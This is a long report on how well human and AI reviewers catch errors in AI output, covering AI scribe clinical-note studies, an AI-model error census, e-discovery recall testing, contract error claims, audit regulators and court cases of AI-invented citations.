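This conclusion does not carry over directly to document review, because the study counted calling a true statement false the same as calling a false one true, and about a third of its statements were false. The checker in the worked example left 5 errors among 9,509 unflagged items. If each missed error takes ten hours to put right and a reviewer would find 70% of them, reading an unflagged item would save 13 seconds on average, so any check that takes longer isn't worth making. If the item is a dose and a missed error could kill someone, ten hours understates the harm and much longer checks would be justified.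 The study's method can allow for goals other than accuracy, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

### Changing the reviewer's task

Most remedies use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them. Doing the work without AI might then be cheaper.

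One proposal is to have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. This should make their errors more independent of the AI's, which is what makes a second checker valuable. The fact-checking study offers some support. The correlation between the AI's estimates and those of people working without it was only 0.13 to 0.20, so people who judge first do add something new. But when Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best possible combination of human and AI estimates, it was no more accurate than automating the cases where the AI was confident and leaving the rest to people. The human estimates in that calculation came from people who had already seen the AI's, so it doesn't show how much judging first would add. Judging first also takes more work, because the reviewer has to do a complete check without help and then compare the results. For a contract, that means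 reading all of it before opening the software's list.

Beck and colleagues tested requiring reviewers to correct any error they flagged, and it made people flag less. Reviewers only had to type one number, which takes seconds, so having to redraft a clause might put people off more. Beck and colleagues recommend having one person judge and another correct, so that calling something wrong takes no more effort than approving it. They did not test this arrangement, and it needs a second person's time for every flag. A firm could get a similar balance by also adding a step to approval, such as entering the page where the reviewer found the figure, but that would take time on every item, including the great majority that are right.

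According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at didn't help either. Filming them made them find more targets overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Having two people search produced mixed results.

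Paying for accuracy had no clear effect in the emissions experiment, but the bonus was small and only one worker in ten could win it. The fact-checkers earned money for every right answer and still spent less time when the AI was confident, with good reason.

When errors are rare, a bonus for overall accuracy can reward people for not checking. If 100 of 10,000 items are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who finds 70 of the errors but wrongly rejects 1% of the correct items is right only 98.7% of the time. Paying for each error found would avoid this. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets in visual search made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

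Support for rotating reviewers comes only from recommendations. Kunz and Le advise firms to rotate the job of checking AI output. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, gives the same advice and also suggests naming a weekly "AI skeptic". The results on attitudes favour choosing people who already doubt AI over rotating the role. Newcomers are also slower. In the emissions experiment, workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. In a law firm, a new reviewer would also know less about the client and might miss an error that a colleague of several years would recognise at once.

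### Planted errors as a remedy

Planted errors can also keep people alert, because they make errors less rare. Many countries require something like this at airports. Software adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener it was a test once they spot it.

Becker and colleagues tested whether extra displays with feedback would help 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 more and told the students after each of these whether it had contained a T. Some students saw a T in all 50, scattered among the real displays, while others saw the 50 in one block, with a T in half of them. Both versions helped students find more of the real Ts without raising false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had earlier tried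 seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also raised false alarms.

The added displays made the task considerably longer. Students had a fifth more displays to search, got three seconds of feedback after each added one, and took about 8% longer over real displays that had no T. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

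Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets help only if they resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes similar to the planted target but did not inspect more of each display. If a law firm plants swapped party names, its reviewers might therefore get better at noticing them but no better at noticing a missing clause.

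Planting enough errors is also harder in documents. To raise the share of wrong items from 1% to 10% in a set of 10,000, a firm would have to plant 900 errors. A reviewer would need 15 hours to deal with them at a minute each.

Coney recommends a lighter version for banks, in which managers occasionally insert errors, record who catches them and share the results anonymously. A few planted errors probably won't change how rare errors seem, but they provide a rough measure of recall. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, their true recall for errors of that kind is probably between 46% and 88%. The firm must also record every planted error and remove it afterwards, because the reviewer may have missed it. Unlike the fake guns in airport screeners' X-ray images, a wrong dose planted in a patient's note stays there until someone takes it out.

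## Errors found in AI-written clinical notes in daily use

In a pilot of ambient scribes at a Californian health system, physicians found a problem in about a third of the draft notes they assessed. They judged that about one draft in 19 had an error that could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. Researchers know far less about the errors that remain after a clinician signs the note.

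### How speech becomes a note

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides an ambient scribe's work into three stages. A microphone records the sound in the room as digital data. Speech-recognition software transcribes it and identifies who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the clinic's format. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can carry through to the note, where fluent sentences may hide it.

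Some errors start with a misheard word. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care. Any doctor would notice that. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, gives an example that is easier to miss, the similar-sounding "do" and "don't".

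An AI scribe can also transcribe a statement correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that listed a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Another draft included a conversation about chemotherapy from when a nurse came in to discuss a different patient.

Even a perfect transcript can lead to a wrong summary. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded that she was vegetarian. The language model may also drop a detail while condensing the conversation. A scribe that only listens can't record what nobody says, such as a swelling the doctor feels but doesn't describe.

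When a visit uses an interpreter, an AI scribe can copy the interpreter's errors into the note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. One scribe included 11 of the errors in its notes and the other included 12. Across both scribes, errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes in 18 of 20 cases, and errors in interpreting the clinician's words did so in 5 of 20.

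In one scene the clinician said to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six. The researchers correctly counted this as an error that did not reach the note, but a real patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and nothing in the note would have shown the mistake.

### A pilot in real care

The most detailed figures from real care come from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the physicians assessed their own drafts of 356 of the 7,545 notes, usually on the day of the visit. They rated the risk of each error if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

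| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Made up something that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased content | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Taylor and colleagues describe the other 337 notes (94.7%) as free from significant errors, although 95 of them had a less serious one.

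The errors rated 5 included a wrong statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Those rated 4 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, a false record of diabetes and a wrong dose in the treatment plan. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The ratings were personal judgments, and a false statement that a patient was taking methadone got only a 3.

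If the assessed notes were typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months. Allowing only for chance, the range is roughly 260 to 620. The true number could be even higher, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. In a simulation, doctors answering patients' messages missed about two thirds of the errors in AI drafts. The table also leaves out mistakes rated 0, such as invented advice about substance abuse.

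The scribe's maker separately measured how much physicians changed the notes, but could supply individual figures for only 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

A note may be unedited because nobody read it or because a physician read it and found it correct. Two thirds of the assessed drafts raised no concern, so physicians who read every draft and corrected only the kinds of problems assessed would have left far more than 15% of them unchanged.

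The amount of editing is also a poor guide to errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, the most of any specialty with reported figures, although none of the 26 drafts they assessed had an error rated above 0. Family doctors changed 8%, yet some of their drafts were among the lowest-scoring in the pilot.

Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes for many reasons, so even an edit to a clinical fact doesn't mean that the draft was wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 real encounters. Clinicians changed orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%) much more often than language style (7.2%). Some of these changes corrected facts, while others added details that a specialist would want or made a diagnosis sound more or less certain.

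### Simulated visits

Simulated visits let researchers check a note against a known conversation. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the scripts aloud with a researcher playing the patient, while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes (70%).

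Omissions made up 83% of the errors by one AI scribe and 54% of those by the other. One draft described an ear examination without saying which ear. Biro and colleagues think that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because the doctor has to remember the missing detail. A doctor who reviews several notes at the end of a clinic is even less likely to remember it.

The 70% covers errors of any size, so the most comparable figure from the California pilot is 32%, not 5.3%. The residents had just read the script aloud and were looking for errors, which probably explains some of the remaining difference.

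The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues for the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written each one.

The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' scored 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. The published averages for separate aspects of quality imply an average gap of at most about 10.5 points across the five visits, so the back pain gap was unusually large. Noise may be the reason, but the study had only one visit of each kind.

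These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as organisation and brevity, so they are not error rates, and a well-written note with one wrong dose could still score well. NEJM Clinician reports that only three clinicians wrote up each visit. They also worked from recordings, away from the pressures of a clinic, so their everyday notes might be worse.

Physicians make errors in their notes too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), experts compared AI-written and physician-written notes for 97 visits and reported made-up content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. All the researchers had ties to the AI scribe's maker. The 20% may also reflect how strictly the raters judged as much as actual invention by the physicians.

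### A census with AI reviewers

The California pilot relied on physicians to notice errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models instead. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The scribes were products in everyday use, but the consultations were simulated. Of these, 57 came from a British collection and 45 from an American one, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though not scribes.

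Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It reported 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of these, using the full note and transcript, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

The models upheld 618 of the suspected errors, about one in ten. These appeared in 177 of the notes (31.3%). Different searches often found the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The table shows the five largest groups.

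| Kind of error | Reports upheld | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | A dose of up to two paracetamol tablets became one |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | The note had the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became a date in August 2026 |
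| Examinations that never took place | 42 | 13 | A note of a telephone call recorded examination findings |

In another note, the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the patient had received the thumb splint.

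The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

### One instruction, eight times as many errors

Fox and colleagues then tested how much these results depended on the reviewers. They compared verdicts under two instructions on 1,295 suspected errors from 115 of the notes. Under the sceptical instruction, used in the census, a model had to refute a suspected error if it defensibly could, and reject it when unsure. Under the everyday instruction, the model judged whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

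| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding ties | Sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Everyday | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Claude Opus 5 judged the same suspected errors from the same notes and transcripts both times, and the new instruction alone raised the share it upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. With that instruction, it upheld all 134 errors that the three models had upheld together, plus 889 others. This is the pattern expected when a checker's threshold for flagging errors changes and little else does.

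Given the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5 found an error in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. Combining several models did not resolve this difference, because the combined result stayed close to that of Claude Opus 5 alone.

Between 28% and 97% of these notes contain an error, depending on who judges and by what standard. There is no answer key to show which figure is right. The everyday instruction is closer to what most people would mean by checking a note, but harmless problems also count as errors under it. With that instruction, 88.5% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading were upheld, compared with 4.3% for the three models under the sceptical instruction.

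Two clinicians checked samples of the census results without knowing which suspected errors the models had upheld. A physician who was an author of the study judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be real, as did a clinician with no other part in the study for 12 of 12. Most of the 618 are therefore probably real, but the samples were so small that the true share could be as low as about three quarters.

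The clinicians also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. Those 13 came from 1,697 errors that the models had rated highly important but rejected. If most of the 1,697 are real, the census excluded more real errors than it counted.

Another possible explanation is that clinicians tend to agree with any plausible complaint they are shown. Together they accepted 45 of 46 items, and neither sample included complaints known to be false. There is some evidence against this explanation. In a separate check of ten rejected omissions, the physician author agreed with eight of the rejections and left two undecided. But most of those items showed only part of the note, which makes them harder to compare with the rest.

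### Why published error rates disagree

The census shows that two teams could study the same notes and publish very different error rates without either making a mistake. The rate also depends on the standard human reviewers apply, and few studies measure that effect. Fox and colleagues cite research by one scribe maker in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

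Studies also count different things, which may explain why the hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% mentioned in *Beyond human ears* are so far below the figures above. In a large study cited by Fox and colleagues, for example, doctors found made-up content in 1.47% of *sentences*. If a note has 30 sentences and such errors are independent, 36% of notes would contain at least one. In practice errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

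Officials in Ontario tested 20 AI scribes and found that all had at least one problem and 45% made something up (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). These figures can make the scribes sound worse than they are, because a scribe that invented one detail in one test note would count the same as one that did so in every note.

The reviewers' standard can change which kind of error looks most common. Omissions were 54% and 83% of the errors for the two scribes in Biro's study, but 23% in the census. The census models upheld 24.6% of suspected inventions and 6.1% of suspected omissions. Checking an invention means comparing the note with the transcript, but upholding an omission also requires a judgment that the fact belonged in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that in 10 of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a busy reader might not look.

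In the census, 15.4% of notes had an omission, close to the 18% in the California pilot. The similarity may be partly luck, since the two studies used very different methods.

Products do still differ. Biro and colleagues used the same reviewers for both scribes, and the share of omissions still differed by 29 points. But the standard used to judge errors can also distort comparisons between products. Under the sceptical instruction, the census models upheld 4.5 times as large a share of suspected errors for one scribe as for another. Under the everyday instruction, the largest ratio between any two scribes was 1.2, and two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking.

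A hospital choosing a scribe should therefore test every candidate on the same consultations, with the same reviewers and instructions, instead of comparing the rates that vendors publish. Model fees were about $530 for the whole census, or less than a dollar a note. But the sample has to be large, because with 115 notes the margin of error ran from about 20% to 37%, too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten points.

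### After the clinician signs

All these rates are for drafts, but the next doctor relies on the signed note. Taylor Anderson, a researcher at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that no current research examined the note after the clinician had edited it.

The nearest evidence concerns notes made with speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If physicians reviewed scribe drafts equally well, and 5.3% of drafts had a serious error, about one signed note in 150 would still have one. If they missed two thirds of the errors, about one in 28 would. A clinic that signs 100 notes a day would sign one with a serious error about every day and a half in the first case, and three or four a day in the second.

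Good review also takes time. *For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, which would use up much of the time the scribe was meant to save.

Some studies of AI scribes in daily use can't detect errors that clinicians miss before signing. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) judged drafts by comparing them with the notes that clinicians submitted, which it treated as correct. If a clinician missed a wrong dose in a draft, the submitted note would contain the same dose, and the comparison would count it as correct.

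*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* describes a randomised trial with 238 physicians and 72,369 patient encounters, large enough to reveal fairly rare errors. In a survey, clinicians in the trial said the AI notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The researchers did not audit the notes, so the trial gives no error rate for the drafts or the signed versions.

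An error in a signed note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that later notes copy text from earlier ones, and that referrals, billing codes and other AI tools also draw on those notes. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. A wrong dose may pass into the next medication list, where it looks like an established fact. Clinicians spread errors by copying and pasting long before AI scribes existed.

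The evidence on harm is weaker still. The ratings in the California pilot describe what an error could do if nobody corrected it. Anderson's 2025 test of five scribes also assessed potential harm, and found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. None of the studies described here followed patients to see whether errors changed their treatment.

To measure which errors reach the record, researchers would need to compare the recording of each visit with both the AI draft and the signed note, judging the two versions by one standard. They would also need to apply the same standard to notes that clinicians wrote without AI to tell whether AI scribes make the record better or worse. To find out whether the remaining errors caused harm, they would have to trace each one through later notes, prescriptions and test orders.

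## AI review in law firms and audit firms: measured misses and known failures

Lawyers routinely estimate how many documents they miss when searching for documents in a lawsuit, whereas researchers have yet to measure the errors left in signed clinical notes. In the US, each side must hand over all "responsive" documents, meaning those that the other side's requests cover. A large case can involve millions of emails and files, so law firms used software to search them long before generative AI. They often check the search with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it left out.

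### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a search of 100,000 documents flags 10,000 and leaves 90,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 300 from the 90,000 and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the 90,000 were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the lawyer can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%.

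But 0.99% of 90,000 is 891 documents. If the search found 9,000 relevant documents, its recall is at least 91%. If it found only 1,000, its recall could be as low as 53%. To show 95% recall in the second case, the lawyer would need a clean sample of about 5,000 documents.

This reading is unavoidable. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that checking the flagged items, however many, can't put a useful limit on what a search missed. They also prove that no other way of choosing the sample needs far fewer items than simple random sampling. Each sample can be used for only one test. If the lawyer finds a missed document and rewrites the search to catch it, the new search needs a fresh sample, because the old one helped to design it.

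Their main formulas also assume that whoever reads the sample judges every document correctly.

### A perfect score for a search that missed a third

In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways of searching 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

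In the first search, software ranked the documents and a 24-person team read them in that order, deciding which were relevant. The software used their decisions to update the ranking. In the second, a lawyer wrote instructions for a generative AI tool, aiR for Review, which labelled every document. A specialist then read 1,000 random documents without seeing the AI's labels and judged 73 of them relevant. The table combines figures from Keeling's *Results Are In* and Cormack and Grossman's *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026). Keeling co-wrote the study, and his article appeared on the website of Relativity, which makes both tools.

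| | Ranking software and reviewers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.4% | 87.7% |
| Plausible range for recall | 52% to 75% | 78% to 94% |
| Precision | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Relevant share of the documents left out | 3% | 1% |
| Hours of human work | 1,123 | 18 |

The review had a recall of 64%, so it missed more than a third of the relevant documents, even though only 3% of the documents it left out were relevant. The missed documents were a small share of those left out because that set was large and only 7.3% of all the sampled documents were relevant.

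The standard elusion test on the first search put recall even higher, at 100%, because it found no relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the study's explanation that the sample came only from documents the reviewers had never seen. The reviewers had seen and rejected most of the missed documents. By Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software showed them 97.2% of the relevant documents, and they rejected about a third of those. Each wrong rejection also became a training example for the software.

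Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, shows how large the effect can be with an invented case of five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled for a second reading | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant on second reading | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

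An elusion test uses only the sample from the last column and assumes the reviewers were right about the rest. This gives an estimated recall of 76% (250,000 out of 330,000). Using all three samples gives an estimate of 37% (225,000 out of 605,000).

Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks on the other side. But the effect also appears in a 2024 comparison he cites, which used 169,000 documents from a real case. It includes five instances in which the elusion method gave a much higher recall than the fuller sample: 94% against 65%, 91% against 55%, 89% against 69%, 67% against 42%, and 40% against 24%.

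Some judges now require more than the elusion test. In two large US cases, one over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and one over the price of insulin, the courts ordered samples from all three groups.

Forrest's article contains at least two errors. Its table gives the last row's total as 530,000, but the row's three figures add up to 605,000, which is the total used in the text. Its footnote for the Uber order gives the docket number of the insulin case.

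### How good the AI search was

The widely reported recall figures of 88% for the AI and 64% for the ranking software are not comparable, because only the software's figure excluded documents that human reviewers rejected. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall for both tools using each method. Counting everything each tool selected, recall was 88% for the AI and 97.2% for the software, which reached that figure by selecting three quarters of the collection. Counting only documents that the reviewers also accepted, recall was 59.5% for the AI and 64% for the software.

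Adding the reviewers' judgment to the AI's selection would therefore have cut its recall by 28 points. The earlier calculation for two checkers assumed that the second recognises every real error the first finds, but these reviewers did not recognise what the AI found. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the result, since their own older search methods come out best in their analysis.

The specialist's judgments were also open to dispute. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two readers as the share of documents called relevant by at least one that were called relevant by both. Agreement between the specialist and the reviewers was 0.32. In earlier studies, it was between 0.16 and 0.35 for pairs of professional reviewers, and between 0.60 and 0.81 for one expert who judged the same documents twice. Some of the reviewers' "misses" may be reasonable differences of opinion.

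After the blind reading, the specialist looked again at 151 documents that the AI had flagged and he had rejected, now with the AI's reasons in view, and changed ten to relevant. Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find what he had overlooked. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, replies that nobody can tell whether the changes were correct or the AI merely persuaded him, because no second expert judged them. The study also didn't test whether seeing the AI's reasons would lead him to reject documents he had accepted.

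Vendors report higher figures. In a March 2025 press release, ChannelBiz's *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review*, the software company Syllo estimates its average recall over ten reviews at 97.8%, with precision of 79.7%. It also reports an estimated recall of 100% in several reviews, which means only that the samples contained no missed documents. Redgrave's reviewers also scored 100%.

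None of these figures predicts how well AI finds a wrong detail. Many words in an email can show that it is relevant, while a wrong dose may differ from the right one by a single digit. The search tool labels a whole document and doesn't have to locate or explain an error. A lawyer may lose little by missing an email, because replies or copies often contain the same information, but no duplicate makes up for missing a wrong payment date in a contract. Cameron adds that every result in the Redgrave study is a yes-or-no label. Lawyers also use these tools to write summaries and chronologies, for which there is no comparable test.

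### Errors in signed contracts

Spellbook, which sells AI software for reviewing contracts, claims that 60% of contracts filed with the US securities regulator contain errors. Its *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* describes a review of 3,019 contracts that more than 500 public companies filed between 2005 and 2026. All were signed agreements, so they had already passed the drafters, the other side's lawyers and whoever prepared the filing.

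The software reported 3,661 issues, or 1.2 per contract, and gave 94 of them its highest severity grade, which is for mistakes that substantially harm at least one party. One loan agreement gives the limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. A technology company's bonds start earning interest on the day they mature, thirty years after their issue. In a bank's 2005 charter amendment, someone typed an angry, obscene note in the middle of a clause. The chief financial officer signed the amendment, and it stayed on the regulator's public website for more than twenty years.

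Those examples are plainly errors, but Spellbook's definition covers anything "a careful lawyer would want to review before signing", including ambiguities and clauses that may not work as written. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement elsewhere that it counted only objective mistakes. An ambiguity can be deliberate if the parties could not agree on clearer wording.

Spellbook also used its own product to find the issues and gives no false alarm rate. It calls the 60% a floor because it set the software to flag less than usual and ignored anything that depended on missing schedules or other documents. But 60% is a floor only if nearly all the flags are right. If a third were false alarms, spread evenly, the share of contracts with a real issue would be between 40% and 60%. Some errors may also have entered the filed copy when someone prepared it, after the parties had signed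 a correct one.

The rate of serious errors is probably the more useful figure. It was 3.1 per 100 contracts overall, but 15 per 100 in agreements to buy notes (a form of company debt) and 12 per 100 in agreements to buy shares or assets. These tend to be long contracts that lawyers negotiate clause by clause.

Spellbook's average also shows why the elusion test is hard to use on contracts. With 500 details per contract, as assumed earlier, and 1.2 errors, a checker that finds three quarters of the errors leaves 0.3 per contract, or about one in every 1,650 unflagged details. A lawyer who sampled 300 unflagged details would find nothing wrong five times out of six, even though the checker had missed a quarter of the errors.

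### What audit regulators have found

Audit regulators have not published miss rates for AI on live audits. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

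All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form. Most reapproved a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on its owner to notice the change. One firm required reapproval at least every three years. An owner who overlooks a change of model in an AI tool could miss a jump in false alarms like the one between Claude versions in Panda's test.

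(The FRC's web version of this review carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from the official PDF and that no person has verified the result.)

The six firms' answers date from spring 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use it to perform audit procedures and write up the work, but the FRC saw only limited use of it in the audits it inspected over the past year. Older kinds of AI, such as tools that score transactions or match them to evidence, were increasingly common. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI in audits, which may soon show whether they have begun to measure its effects.

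In March 2026 the FRC issued guidance to audit firms on generative AI and on agents, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves, including how to reduce the risks. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator on these technologies.

General audit inspection results provide little information about AI. *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (CPIA, 2026) reports that 79% of the 116 UK audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports continued improvement in the 2025 US inspections. Inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so an audit can pass despite missing an error, or fail when the accounts are correct.

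CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) also questions the American improvement, arguing that the PCAOB's inspectors may be under pressure to overlook failings at the largest firms. It infers this from staff cuts and a change of leadership, which is weaker support than evidence from the inspections. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said the regulator had fallen behind on AI.

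Investigations may reveal more than routine inspections. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that the FRC will look closely at AI in its cases and expects those under investigation to explain how they used it. It also says that audit firms have sent the FRC incomplete or inaccurate material, partly because of faulty search logic and errors in human review. Auditors' document searches evidently fail in some of the same ways as lawyers' do.

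### Failures traced through the checks

In Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance case, a lawyer used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates. They based the brief on it without knowing that AI had produced the research, and without asking. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, at least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented.

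Michael Wilner, the retired judge supervising that part of the case, wrote in a May 2025 order that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked up the decisions it cited. When he asked about two that he couldn't find, the lawyers removed those two and filed the brief again with other invented material still in it. His question should have prompted them to check the whole brief. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

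Reviews by Deloitte and an Australian government department both missed fabricated material in a Deloitte report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The government paid the firm 440,000 Australian dollars for the report and published it in July 2025. The Associated Press wrote that October that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic works that don't exist.

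Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Searching a library catalogue would also have revealed that the book did not exist. Deloitte agreed to return part of the fee, and the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a reader who found one invented source would have good reason to check the others before relying on the report.

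In a third case, the check never took place. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a restraining order in July 2025 that misquoted state law and named people who were not parties to the case. He later told a US senator that a law clerk had drafted it with an AI tool and that the court had published an early draft before its usual review. A system that blocked publication until a citation check was complete might have prevented this, but more careful reviewers could not have, because the draft was published before it reached them.

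### Why counting cases does not give an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material that AI invented. The list had more than 500 entries in November 2025 and was growing by a few a day. At that pace, it would have well over 1,000 by late 2026.

The count leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly corrected. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The list could be growing because lawyers use AI more, because opponents and judges have learned to look for fabrications, or because the errors have become more frequent. Spellbook fairly points out that ordinary human mistakes in contracts don't attract headlines the way invented cases do.

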